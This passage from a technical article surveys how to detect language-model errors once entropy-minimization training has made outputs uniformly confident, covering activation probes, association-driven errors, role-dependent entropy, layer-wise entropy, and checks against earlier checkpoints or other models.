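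Probes also got worse on repeated errors, but they still ranked answers fairly well. This is the best evidence that activations can reveal errors when sampling no longer does. But it comes from released models, whose repeated errors may differ from those that entropy minimization creates. If a model's answers to a question varied before entropy minimization, its activations might still show more sign of an error than they would for a misconception learned in pretraining.

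To add a second model, the researchers gave it the first model's question and answer, then trained another probe on the second model's activations. The final score was a weighted average:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose $\lambda$ on validation questions. The reasoning is that different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. That figure probably understates the overlap, because it leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

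On repeated SciQ errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model's own activations scored 0.825, and a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that only read the answers scored 0.813. Because the scores were so close, part of what the Qwen probe detected was probably a general sign that the answer was implausible, rather than private knowledge that Qwen had failed to express.

### Recall and truth

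*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, a strong learned link between Barack Obama and Chicago can help a model say correctly that he studied there, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there.

They tested the idea by blocking the network's attention to the subject of a question and measuring how much the output changed. They classed an error as driven by an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors had AUROCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.69 for those errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors.

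Some of this difference comes from the definition, which selects errors that resemble correct answers inside the network. But the researchers also found similarities in parts of the network that they hadn't used to sort the errors. Association-driven errors were also more common on popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the best-known subjects and 1% about the least known. Sharpening favours whichever answer is already most probable, and a strong false association is a likely reason for a wrong answer to be the most probable one. A correctness probe may therefore be weakest on the errors that entropy minimization reinforces.

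### Entropy depends on who wrote the text

Even for a single model, token entropy depends on more than the question. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These two kinds of text differ in several ways, so they also had five instruction-tuned models read their own and one another's responses to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own responses. Placing a response in the assistant's turn lowered Llama's entropy more than placing it in the user's turn.

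Models had lower entropy on their own text than on other models' text, and this gap grew with model size. It was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey measured the gap across the checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, testing each checkpoint on text it had generated itself. The base model showed no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, a gap appeared only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the other formats, and RLVR widened it.

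An entropy threshold fitted on reference answers pasted into a prompt would therefore be too high for answers the model writes itself. Entropy also depends on sampling temperature. Even in a base model, it stayed roughly level through a response at temperature 1 but fell steadily at lower temperatures, as predictable tokens made the next ones more predictable.

Moving an answer into the user's turn would probably raise its measured entropy, but that wouldn't necessarily make entropy a useful warning of hallucination again, because the entropy of right answers would rise too. The study compared entropies across roles and authors but didn't test whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

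### Entropy layer by layer

Output entropy can also be low even when uncertainty stays high through many of the network's earlier layers. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, measured entropy at intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10 in the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20 in a version trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

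High entropy in the trained model's middle layers may not be a reliable substitute for the uncertainty signal lost from its output. The logit lens computes this entropy using an output matrix that fits the last layer, so a high value could mean that training changed how the middle layers encode a prediction, rather than that the model was undecided.

Meng and colleagues found the opposite link to correctness. They recorded the first layer at which each token's entropy dropped to 0.25 nats, divided that layer's number by the total number of layers, and averaged over the response. In a 28-layer model, three tokens that settle at layers 8, 20 and 28 give $(8+20+28)/(3\times28)\approx0.67$. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 17% in the group of responses that settled earliest to 41% in the group that settled latest.

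This measure is a weak detector, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The researchers tested it on samples from base models, so their results don't show whether it works within a model that has been through reinforcement learning. In their data, late uncertainty tended to accompany correct answers, so treating it as a sign of error would get the direction wrong.

Some neurons, called entropy neurons, scale the logits up or down much as a temperature does. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar strengths, before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

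### Asking an earlier checkpoint

An operator who has kept a copy of the model from before sharpening can use it to score the new model's answers. In the bridge example, the earlier copy assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1932 and 0.9 to the easier question's answer. It therefore still ranks the bridge question as more doubtful, even after sharpening has made the new model's samples agree with one another on both questions.

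For a short factual answer, the earlier model can compute the answer's probability in a single pass. For mathematics, this would work badly if the earlier model also read the new model's working, which largely determines the final answer. It would be better to let the earlier model solve the problem several times and count how many of its $M$ answers match the new one:

$$c(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\,[\,a_j \text{ means the same as } a\,]$$

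Counting matches also avoids the problem that G. and Lindsey identify, which is that the new model's text is unfamiliar to the earlier model and can raise the earlier model's token entropy because of its style. Sampling takes extra compute, but an operator could train a probe on the new model's activations to predict $c(a)$ or the earlier model's semantic entropy, without needing reference answers. None of the studies above tested this, or an earlier checkpoint as an error detector for a sharpened language model.

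The earlier model may lack a skill that training added. Wilson and colleagues' vote-trained model came to favour the right answer on some problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong. The original model would have given those right answers little support, so a detector relying on that support would have flagged some of them as errors. Longer or more effective training would produce more of these false alarms.

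The two versions will also share most of their errors. In He and colleagues' tests on single problems, training rarely changed the leading answer, so checking whether the old and new models agree would catch few errors. The earlier checkpoint is useful only to the extent that its confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and its confidence in a common misconception may already have been high.

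### Asking a different model

A model from another family is more likely to disagree with a repeated error, but it may also disagree with right answers because it is weaker. Suppose a model gives 100 confident answers, of which 80 are right. A second model repeats 10% of the errors and misses 10 of the right answers. A system that accepts only the answers on which both models agree gives 70 right answers and 2 wrong ones, an error rate of 2.8% at 72% coverage. If the second model repeats half of the errors instead, the system gives 10 wrong answers out of 80, an error rate of 12.5%.

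Models trained on similar text can share misconceptions, especially about well-known subjects, so an operator cannot safely assume the lower figure. The operator can estimate the overlap by labelling a sample of the answers on which both models agree. The second model also needs to stay outside the label-free training. If both models trained on votes that included each other's answers, the training would partly reward them for agreeing, and they could converge on the same errors.
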